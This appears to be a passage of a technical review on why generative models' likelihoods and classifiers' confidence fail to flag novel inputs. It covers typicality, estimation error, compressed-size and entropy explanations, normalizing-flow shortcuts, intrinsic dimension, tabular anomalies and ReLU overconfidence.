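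The second consequence is that a wrong model can detect novelty better than a perfect one. Suppose only two images exist. The familiar source produces image A 60% of the time and image B 40%, while the novel source produces A 90% of the time and B 10%. A perfect model of the familiar source gives B the lower likelihood, so a likelihood detector ranks B as more novel, even though B is the better sign of familiar data. Its AUROC is 0.35. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the familiar probability divided by the novel probability, which is 0.67 for A and 4 for B. Rescaling these ratios to add up to 1 gives a wrong model that assigns B six times the probability of A. A likelihood detector based on this model has an AUROC of 0.65.

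Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect with images. They treated a Glow model already trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so that its density was known, and generated 40,000 images from it. They then briefly trained a second Glow on those images. The second model fitted new samples worse than the true model, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it was better at detecting celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Its errors had lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the familiar images.

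This is odd, but it is hardly a reason to reject typicality. A density model is fitted only to familiar data, but the best detector also depends on what the novel data look like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data that follow a one-dimensional bell curve centred on zero. A model centred on zero describes these data perfectly, but moving its centre ever further left makes it better at detecting novel data that lie to the right.

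### Is the choice of the typical set arbitrary?

The usual argument for the typical set is that it is small and still contains nearly every sample, so anything outside it is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues object that other sets have the same two properties. In the coin example, one could take out the sequence of ten tails followed by 90 heads and put in the sequence of 100 heads. The new set is the same size and has a slightly higher total probability. By the same reasoning, 100 heads would now count as familiar and the removed sequence as novel.

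The objection is sound but limited. The defining property of the typical set is that its members have nearly equal probabilities, and novelty detection does not require that property.

Still, most people would reasonably find 100 heads in a row suspicious, because they have a plausible alternative in mind. A two-headed coin would produce that sequence every time, which makes the sequence 37,650 times as likely with that coin as with the original one. Typicality tests work in the same way when the novel inputs are unusually simple, as house numbers are, and are less useful when the novel inputs differ in some other way.

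### Estimation error as the cause

The rival explanation is estimation error. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the true distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the image's density under that distribution is zero, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong. They concede that the assumption behind this argument is untestable.

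A model can wrongly give every novel image a higher probability than any familiar one and still generate mostly familiar images. This could explain why these models generate decent photographs and never seem to generate house numbers. Suppose the familiar source produces one million images with equal probability and never produces 10,000 novel ones. A model wrongly shifts 1% of its total probability to the novel images and spreads it evenly among them. Each novel image then has a probability of 1 in a million, compared with 0.99 in a million for each familiar image, but 99% of the images the model generates are familiar. Its average negative log-likelihood on familiar data rises only from 13.82 to 13.83. With just 100 novel images, shifting 0.01% of the total probability would be enough to make each one more likely than any familiar image.

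In the 2018 experiments the gap was much larger, about 3,300 bits per image. For the model to generate house numbers so rarely, photographs would have to occupy a region more than 2^3,300 times as large as the one house numbers occupy. Spread over the 3,072 values in an image, that is a factor of only about 2.1 per value. This is plausible for smooth images, because far more combinations of pixels produce a texture than a smooth surface.

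The training method makes such errors easy to make. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving a training example almost no probability, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to data unlike the training examples. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of a known set of novel images, and it learned to do so without fitting the familiar data noticeably worse. The architecture can therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training finds. But developers who already have the novel images don't need such a detector to recognise them.

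On the estimation-error account, the typicality test works because it compensates for the model's mistake. If a model wrongly gives images of house numbers a very high likelihood, that likelihood is far from the average, and a two-sided test flags them. The test's success is therefore compatible with both the typicality explanation and the estimation-error explanation.

### What defenders of typicality can answer

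The typicality explanation can be defended by narrowing it to a claim about the model. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, which anyone can sample from, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly dispute claims about the true source of the data. We can test whether an input resembles the model's usual output without deciding whether house numbers have any density in the true source of CIFAR-10.

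Wang and colleagues fitted a plain bell curve, with no neural network, to the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs. Flagging images with low likelihood scored 0.02 on house numbers, worse than with deep models, while flagging images whose likelihood was either too low or too high scored 0.76. The reversal is therefore not specific to deep networks. But this is weaker evidence against estimation error than it looks, because a bell curve is a very poor model of photographs.

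In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a variational autoencoder as the true source of the data, so they could approximate the correct densities. They made outliers by setting half of each image's code to zero, which tends to raise the true density, and then trained two other models on 80,000 ordinary samples. PixelCNN++ correctly gave the outliers a higher likelihood. An energy-based model, a type researchers had credited with giving house numbers a low likelihood, separated the outliers from ordinary samples much less than the true densities did. So an accurate model should sometimes give novel inputs a high likelihood, and a low likelihood for one can be an error. However, they designed these outliers to have high densities, and whether house numbers resemble them is the point in dispute.

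*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) raises a further objection to the estimation-error account. Likelihoods also fail to separate novel images from images that the model itself generates, which are familiar to it by definition. The reversal can therefore exist within a single distribution, without any comparison to a true source. But the same reversal would occur in the example with a million images, because almost everything the faulty model generates would be familiar and would score lower than the novel images.

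Better models have not settled the matter. Li and colleagues trained flow models of several sizes on celebrity faces and found that a better fit to new faces did not steadily improve the detection of CIFAR-10 photographs. The modern flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still scored only 0.105 on house numbers. If estimation error were simply poor overall fit, detection should have improved more. Zhang and colleagues can reply that the relevant errors involve too little probability to affect the overall fit. That is consistent with the evidence, but it also makes their explanation hard to refute.

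*Resultant* (2024) reviews both explanations and calls the fundamental cause of the reversal unresolved. But *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still presents the typical set as the reason.

### Typicality tests with several models

Both explanations can be partly right. A typicality test needs the typical set of the true source, and an imperfect model gives a distorted version of it. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) measured this distortion on artificial data with a known density, a mixture of 20 well-separated bell curves in 100 dimensions. They trained five models of the same form as the true source, so each could in principle have learned it perfectly.

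Each model used only about 12 of its 20 bell curves, stretching some of them over several clusters and the empty space between. The models' typical sets contained 93% to 96% of the true samples, so familiar data would rarely have caused a false alarm. But only 34% to 43% of the samples generated by the models were typical of the true source. A test based on one model would therefore accept large regions that it should reject, and checking it on familiar data would not reveal this.

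Laine and Tomlin's remedy is to accept an input only if it is typical for all five models. They generated 1,000 samples from each model and kept the 39.9% that passed this stricter test. Of those, 94.8% were typical of the true source, about the same share as for samples drawn from the source itself. The test still accepted 96.6% of samples from the true source.

They also proved two theorems that explain why this can work. If every model is close enough to the true source, their typical sets all share some region with the true source's typical set. If two models differ enough from each other, their typical sets overlap only a little. When both conditions hold, the shared region lies almost entirely within the true typical set. The conditions are strict, and Laine and Tomlin don't offer them as a practical guide.

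The method depends on the models making different mistakes. In the artificial example they did, because each run merged different clusters. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) gives a general reason to hope for this, namely that many different density models can fit the same training data. The mistakes of image models seem to differ less. Choi and colleagues reported a perfect score on house numbers by penalising disagreement among five models, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce it with their own Glow models, and Bomatter and colleagues obtained an AUROC of only 0.332 with five modern flows.

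## Other mathematical explanations of misleading likelihoods

The dispute over typical sets and estimation error does not settle why the reversal appears in models trained on photographs but not in models trained on house numbers. House numbers are simpler images, and several explanations start from this difference. They disagree about what "simpler" means and how simplicity affects the likelihood.

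### Variance and the graying test

Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation of their own alongside the 2018 results. They approximated the model's log-density near a point x₀ by its height, slope and curvature there, and used this to compare the average log-likelihoods of two datasets. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the height. It also cancels the slope if both datasets have their mean at x₀, which leaves

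average log p(novel) − average log p(familiar) ≈ ½ Tr[C(Σ_novel − Σ_familiar)]

C contains the second derivatives of the log-density at x₀. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how much the pixel values vary and how they vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so the dataset with the smaller variance has the higher average log-density.

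For a single value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the curvature of the log-density is −1 everywhere and the formula is exact. Novel data with the same mean and half the standard deviation have a variance of 0.25, so their average log-density is higher by ½ × 0.75 = 0.375. Over 3,072 independent values, the gap is 1,152.

Nalisnick and colleagues worked the formula out for the version of Glow that stretches space identically for every image. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The predicted advantage of the house numbers is

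(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2s²

where the a's depend on the weights the model has learned and s² is the variance of its noise-like code. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula favours house numbers whatever the weights. This fits the finding that neither early stopping nor averaging five models helped.

If this explanation is right, shrinking an image's variance should also raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving pixel values towards 128, the middle of the range, which makes a picture greyer without changing what it shows. The likelihood of both the photographs and the house numbers rose.

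But graying also makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the test does not isolate variance as the cause. The faint-noise experiment by Lu and colleagues separates the two effects. Their noisy house numbers had a variance of 0.05027 per value, still well below the 0.062 that the channel figures imply for CIFAR-10. The variance formula therefore predicts that the house numbers would still score higher than CIFAR-10, but they scored lower. However, the formula is a crude approximation, as Nalisnick and colleagues say, and the two datasets' means differ by up to 38 pixel levels at some positions.

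### Complexity and compressed size

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an image's simplicity by how well it compresses. They averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks and enlarged each result to the original size, ending with a single flat colour. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the images higher likelihoods as the blocks grew, although none resembled a photograph.

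They then compressed images from a dozen collections with ordinary lossless methods such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9. A detector could therefore use the file size instead of the neural network's likelihood and perform about the same.

Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

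S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher score means a more novel image. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits per dimension under the model and 3 under the compressor, while a photograph takes 3.5 and 5. Their scores are −0.6 and −1.5, so the house number now counts as more novel. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that uses L bits for an image is equivalent to a model that assigns the image a probability of 2^(−L).

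The table shows the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images scored as novel | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

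The last row should be close to 0.5, since those images are familiar. Glow's value is 0.618 because Serrà and colleagues took their scores for familiar images from the training set, which the model fits slightly better than new images. This probably also explains some of the improvement on CIFAR-100.

In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) looked for the mechanism that gives simple images high likelihoods in five kinds of normalizing flow. They made CIFAR-10 photographs simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise. Simpler images had codes closer to the centre of the bell curve, where the density is highest. In the three flows whose stretching varies between images, simpler images also had a higher volume term.

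This may also explain why the shell test of typicality caught so few house numbers. Osada and colleagues found that the codes of house numbers lie about 55.4 units from the centre, the same distance as those of familiar images. They suggest that unfamiliar content moves the codes outwards, simplicity moves them inwards, and the two effects happen to cancel out. But they could derive their formula linking complexity to density only for data that follow a bell curve. They inferred from the experiments that it holds for real images, so for those images the formula is more a description of the pattern than an explanation.

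### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, trace the reversal to a standard identity. If q is the source of the novel data and p is the model, then

average log p(novel) = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the novel source. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over the novel data. It is zero if the model matches the novel source exactly and grows as the two become more different.

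Suppose the training data have an entropy of 10 bits and the model fits them perfectly, so its divergence from them is zero. The training data's average log-likelihood is then −10 bits. Novel data with an entropy of 2 bits and a divergence of 5 bits have an average log-likelihood of −2 − 5 = −7 bits. The novel data score 3 bits higher than the training data, even though their divergence correctly indicates that they differ.

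In a small example, a familiar source generates each of four simple images with probability 1/128 and divides the remaining 97% equally among 1,061 complex ones. A novel source generates only the four simple images, equally often. A perfect model of the familiar source gives each simple image a base-2 log-probability of −7 and each complex one about −10.1. A threshold on low likelihood would therefore reject the complex images first, even though they make up nearly all the familiar data.

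Novel inputs can have a higher average likelihood than familiar ones even if most of them score lower. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem limit how often this can happen using Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity strays far from its average. They show that a random novel input outscores a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the difference between the averages and σ² is the sum of the two variances. If the difference is 3 and each variance is 0.5, this probability is at least about 89%, so a detector that flags low likelihoods has an AUROC of at most about 0.11.

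The identity also helps explain why the correction for compressed size works. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model r cancels the entropy, leaving an average of KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p). The typicality test, by contrast, accounts only for the entropy of the familiar data.

The identity holds for every dataset and every model, so it can accommodate any result after the fact. Predicting a reversal would require knowing the entropies and divergences in advance, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure them because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The claim that a perfect model would fail also depends on an assumption in the example, that the familiar source itself produces the simple images 3% of the time. If it never produced them, the divergence would be infinite and a perfect model would give them zero probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that real models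 do not do this, and that poor model fit may therefore be part of the problem.

### The choice of coordinates

A density depends on how one writes the data down. Take a measurement x between 0 and 1 whose density is 2x. A reading of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so a likelihood detector treats 0.1 as the more novel. Now record z = x² instead. Each z corresponds to exactly one x, so no information is lost. The rule for changing variables is

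density of z = density of x ÷ |dz/dx|

which here gives 2x / 2x = 1. Every point now has the same density, and a likelihood detector can do no better than guess. A typicality test is equally helpless, since no point differs from the average.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the same trick works for almost any continuous data. It replaces each value with its cumulative probability, the share of the data that falls below it. When an input has many values, the trick handles them in order, calculating each cumulative probability given the values before it. This spreads the data evenly over a cube.

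Other recodings can rank points by density in almost any order. Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing a single coordinate is enough to give every point any chosen density, within mild limits. With at least two dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of a familiar and a novel point without changing the overall distribution. Converting the data into a standard bell curve, as flows do, is therefore not enough to make density a reliable sign of novelty.

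They also give an example using ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People notice the white pixels. But the shades of black are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white, so black and white have the same density, and a perfect density model flags only the grey.

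Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should flag the same points in any coordinates. The likelihood ratio of two models meets this requirement because a change of variables divides both densities by the same factor. But the user has to choose the comparison model, which amounts to guessing what the novel data look like.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument undermines any guarantee that likelihoods will flag novel inputs, but it does not predict which inputs will score too highly. One recoding favours house numbers and another favours photographs, and the proof does not explain why ordinary pixel values favour house numbers. The proof also applies only to densities, because relabelling discrete images leaves their probabilities unchanged. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested assigned ordinary probabilities to the possible levels of each pixel, and it still showed the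 reversal. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not carry over to discrete data, though they point to similar arbitrary choices there, such as how to divide text into tokens.

### What flows learn about pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside RealNVP, a flow closely related to Glow. Each of its layers leaves some of the pixels visible and transforms the hidden ones:

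new value = (old value + t) × eˢ

A neural network computes t and s from the visible pixels alone. The volume term in the likelihood is the sum of the s values, so training favours large ones. But multiplying by a large eˢ moves the code away from the centre of the bell curve, which lowers the likelihood, unless the hidden pixel's value plus t is near zero. The likelihood is therefore high when −t is a good guess at the hidden pixel.

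In the usual design, visible and hidden pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Predicting that a pixel surrounded by black is also black works for nearly any image. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothes and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. The s values were largest in plain patches, which would explain why simple images score highest.

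They then hid the top or bottom half of each image, so the network could no longer rely on neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the hidden half of a digit poorly, but later layers predicted it almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other half, and the next layer decoded it.

To test whether these shortcuts cause the reversal, Kirichenko and colleagues forced the network's information through a bottleneck. A flow trained on clothes then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothes. A flow trained on celebrity faces also improved, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The shortcuts therefore explain much of the effect, but perhaps not all.

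Ordinary training does little to prevent a model from giving novel images a high likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another that matches it on every training image but also gives a high density to any chosen list of other images. Both fit the training set equally well, so the network's design determines which kind of solution training finds. Penalising high likelihoods on one novel dataset may not help with others. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

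Osada and colleagues object that the architecture of flows cannot be the only cause, because PixelCNN shows the same reversal. They are right that RealNVP's particular layers cannot be the whole explanation. But PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from others, including close neighbours, so their objection does not rule out the broader idea that local patterns dominate the likelihood.

### High density in thin regions

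*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* explains how a model can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate them, if those images have a low intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and it can be much smaller than the number of pixels. For example, points on a circle drawn on paper have two coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one.

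The researchers illustrate the idea with a mixture of two bell curves in three dimensions. The familiar one is shaped like a pancake, with a large standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny one, ε, in the third. The novel one is shaped like a needle, wide in one direction and tiny in two. If the needle holds a small share δ of the total probability, then

density at needle's centre ÷ density at pancake's centre = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

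With σ = 1, ε = one millionth and δ = one thousandth, the needle is about 1,000 times as dense as the pancake but supplies only one sample in a thousand. This also explains the one-way pattern, because data that vary in more directions than the familiar data occupy more volume. If the density there were high, the total probability would be substantial and the model would generate such images.

The resulting detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is small. For a flow, the researchers estimate this dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the code produces a noticeable change in the image. They use the training data to decide how large a change counts as noticeable.

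The table gives AUROCs for flows, with the researchers' own test of the compressed-size correction for comparison.

| Familiar / novel | Likelihood | Compressed-size correction | Likelihood and intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST / Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.935 | 0.864 |
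| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

The compressed-size correction loses much of its accuracy where likelihood alone already worked. The two-part detector keeps that accuracy, but partly because of how the researchers scored it. For each false positive rate, they reported the best recall that any pair of thresholds achieved on the novel data. One option is to switch off the dimension check, so the detector's score can never fall below that of likelihood alone. An operator has to choose one pair of thresholds before seeing the novel data.

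A thin region can have a high density, but the geometry doesn't imply that house numbers fall inside it. The researchers say it would otherwise look like an unbelievable coincidence that they do, and explain it with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings on local pixel patterns.

### Which explanations fit together

Variance, compressed size and entropy all measure how varied a dataset is. For a bell curve, entropy rises with the logarithm of the variance. Shannon showed that entropy sets a lower limit on the average length of a compressed message. These explanations are therefore largely the same idea. For images, compressed size is more useful than variance because it responds to faint noise that barely changes the variance.

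The findings on pixel patterns and thin regions complement this idea. A model that relies on predicting neighbouring pixels will give smooth images a high density whether or not it has seen similar ones. It can still fail to generate smooth images because they occupy so little volume.

The explanations differ on whether a perfect model would fail too. The arguments from entropy and coordinates imply that it could, provided the familiar source can produce the novel inputs. The geometric explanation assumes that the source cannot produce them, and its proponents find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest random noise in the data would make the two sources overlap. That reply is weak, because faint noise would give house numbers a nonzero but vanishingly small density, whereas the models give them a very high one. The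 entropy identity holds in either case, since it also applies to an imperfect model.

### Why the failure is rare in tables

Tabular data, such as medical measurements or bank records, can be used to compare the explanations. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained a simple flow on the normal records in each of 47 tabular datasets and used low likelihood to detect the anomalies. The AUROC fell below 0.5 only on a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. The average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared.

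Kim and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of the failure, which requires that most competing methods beat the likelihood detector and that even the narrowest winning margin be large. No dataset met this definition, but it is very lenient toward the detector, because one competitor that wins narrowly is enough to rule out a failure. On the yeast data, the narrowest margin was 0.0002. The plain count of one reversal in 47 is more informative. But Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

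One reason they give for the difference from images is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They extend the entropy argument to show that the reversal can grow in proportion to the number of features when novel data have sufficiently low entropy. They check this by reducing images to a smaller set of roughly independent components.

| Familiar / novel | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
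|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Fewer dimensions made the reversal milder but did not remove it. An invented example shows why. If each independent feature raises a novel input's log-likelihood above a familiar one's by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is about 0.38 with 10 features and practically zero with 3,072. Adding dimensions magnifies an existing tendency without changing its direction, so dimension cannot explain why the AUROC was above 0.5 on 46 of the 47 tables. The table with the most features, which had 1,555 describing internet advertisements, reached 0.875.

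The other reason is that features in a table depend less on one another. Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. This ratio was at most 2% for their four image collections, but 39% to 81% for the four tables they list as examples. They report that the flow's weaker results came mostly from tables with a low ratio. Of the 28 datasets where the flow was not among the top two methods, 82% had a ratio below one half. But they do not give the corresponding figure for the datasets where it did well, so the comparison is incomplete.

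Kirichenko and colleagues' findings predict the rarity best, because a table has no neighbouring pixels from which to guess a value. The researchers had already tested two tables of physics measurements, each with two classes. They trained a model on each class in turn and treated the other as novel. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so it stayed above 0.5 in both directions, unlike with photographs and house numbers.

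Entropy, variance and complexity could also explain the result if anomalies in tables are usually at least as varied as normal records. That is plausible for faults and frauds, but Kim and colleagues note that the relevant entropies are unknown. The geometric explanation also depends on an unmeasured quantity, the intrinsic dimension of the anomalies relative to that of the normal records. The argument from coordinates gives no reason to expect fewer failures in tables than in images, since the units and scales of a table's columns are at least as arbitrary as pixel values.

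Genomic data would be a harder test. They are tabular, but they have tens of thousands of features that, like pixels, depend strongly on one another. Kim and colleagues excluded genomic data because researchers normally condense such data before looking for anomalies.

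## Proofs and experiments on classifier and chatbot confidence

Low confidence seems as natural a warning as low likelihood, which most classifiers do not compute. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, using a simple score, the probability the classifier gives its top answer. The table gives some of their results.

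| Training data | Novel inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in many typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| Newspaper sentences | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newspaper sentences | Blog posts | 0.61 | 93% |

The digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%, but its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore showed that confidence can rank inputs usefully, but warned that the percentage itself is misleading. Confidence also helped to find errors on familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, although the wrong answers still had a mean confidence of 80%.

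Other researchers soon improved the score. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that divides the raw scores by a constant and slightly adjusts each image before classifying it. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the method cut the share of novel images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

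Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and its raw score for "dog" exceeds its raw score for "cat" by

gap = 0.5 × (weight in kg − 10)

With two classes, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). A 10 kg animal gets 50%, a 14 kg animal gets 88% and a 20 kg animal gets 99.3%. For a 500 kg horse, the gap is 245 and the probability of "dog" is within about one part in 10^106 of 100%. The classifier had no animal that heavy in its training data, yet it gives "dog" a higher probability for the horse than for any actual dog.

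Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, do the same. Their units output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every raw score is a linear function of the input, like the score for weight.

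In the proof, multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the input can't leave a region and return. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually stay in one. From then on, the gap between any two raw scores changes in proportion to α. One class's score gets further and further above the others, and its probability approaches 100%.

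The theorem holds for almost every starting point x, under the very mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Dividing the raw scores by a constant, as the 2017 method does, only moves the point where confidence becomes extreme further out.

However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can move from the origin. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up random images before a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1. When they clipped the pixel values back to the permitted range, 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

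They also measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images and tried a remedy. Half the images in each training batch were smoothed noise, altered to make the classifier as confident as possible. They trained the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on these images. The table gives the results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Mean confidence | AUROC | Mean confidence after remedy | AUROC after remedy |
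|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | – | 94.8% | – |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 0.850 | 26.3% | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 0.872 | 74.5% | 0.858 |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 0.827 | 10.0% | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 0.035 | 11.2% | 0.999 |

Confidence distinguishes house numbers from the familiar photographs much better than likelihood, which ranked the house numbers as more familiar. Confidence usually falls on ordinary novel images, but not far enough to flag them reliably. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar photographs would also accept 78.3% of the house numbers.

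The remedy worked on noise and on house numbers but made no difference on photographs of unfamiliar things, which look much more like the training data. The theorem also still applied, and multiplying the random images by a median factor of 45.3 again produced 99.9% confidence.

The effect requires raw scores that keep growing, so softmax alone does not cause it. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with an older design, the radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump fades to zero, and they prove that the confidence approaches an even split among the classes. They called finding deep networks with the same guarantee a very important open problem.

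### Ambiguous inputs and new ones

Novel inputs can also get high confidence without being far from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which of its labels fits an input, whereas detecting novelty requires determining whether the input comes from a different source. A familiar input can therefore get low confidence because it is ambiguous, and a novel one can get high confidence because it happens to fit one label well.

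Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label. Classifiers are rightly unsure how to label them, even though these photographs are as familiar as any others in ImageNet. Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

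For the opposite case, they trained a small network on cars and trucks and showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, with almost exactly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. Large networks fail in similar ways. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were so confident about pictures of striped textures that several uncertainty scores did about as well as guessing at telling them from familiar images. Across 14 networks and three collections of novel images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of novel ones on average.

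The same happened with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the equivalent threshold, a confidence check accepted about 96% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. This may be harmless, as with the film-review classifier that stayed accurate on business reviews, because both collections had the same task and labels.

Looking inside the classifier, at its representation of the input, can also fail, because training rewards a network only for features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' representations landed almost exactly on top of the cats', apparently because dogs share the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks. This is known as feature collapse. A detector based on Mahalanobis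 distance, which measures how far a representation lies from those of the training data, had an AUROC of 0.537.

Feature collapse is more damaging than a badly chosen threshold. If a model gives a dog and a cat the same representation, it also gives them the same raw scores and confidence, so no calculation on any of these can distinguish them.

To estimate how much information about novelty is missing from the representations, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel examples. They treat its remaining error as irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But practical detectors, which cannot train on the novel examples, did worse than the linear classifier.

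Much of the rest of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the novel data. When the researchers used the novel images to choose the most useful directions in the representation, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one set of novel images made the detector worse on others, so an operator could not choose them in advance.

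### Remedies that did not remove the error

Larger models trained on more data help. A detector based on confidence accepted 83.2% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs with a small network and 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on images from across the internet. But the linear classifier with access to the novel data still had an error above 5% on the largest model. Some of the gains came from models that had already been trained on the supposedly novel classes.

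Another remedy is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited familiar data the models would all agree, but novel inputs would still exist. They tested this by giving the last layer of a network a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and novelty detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

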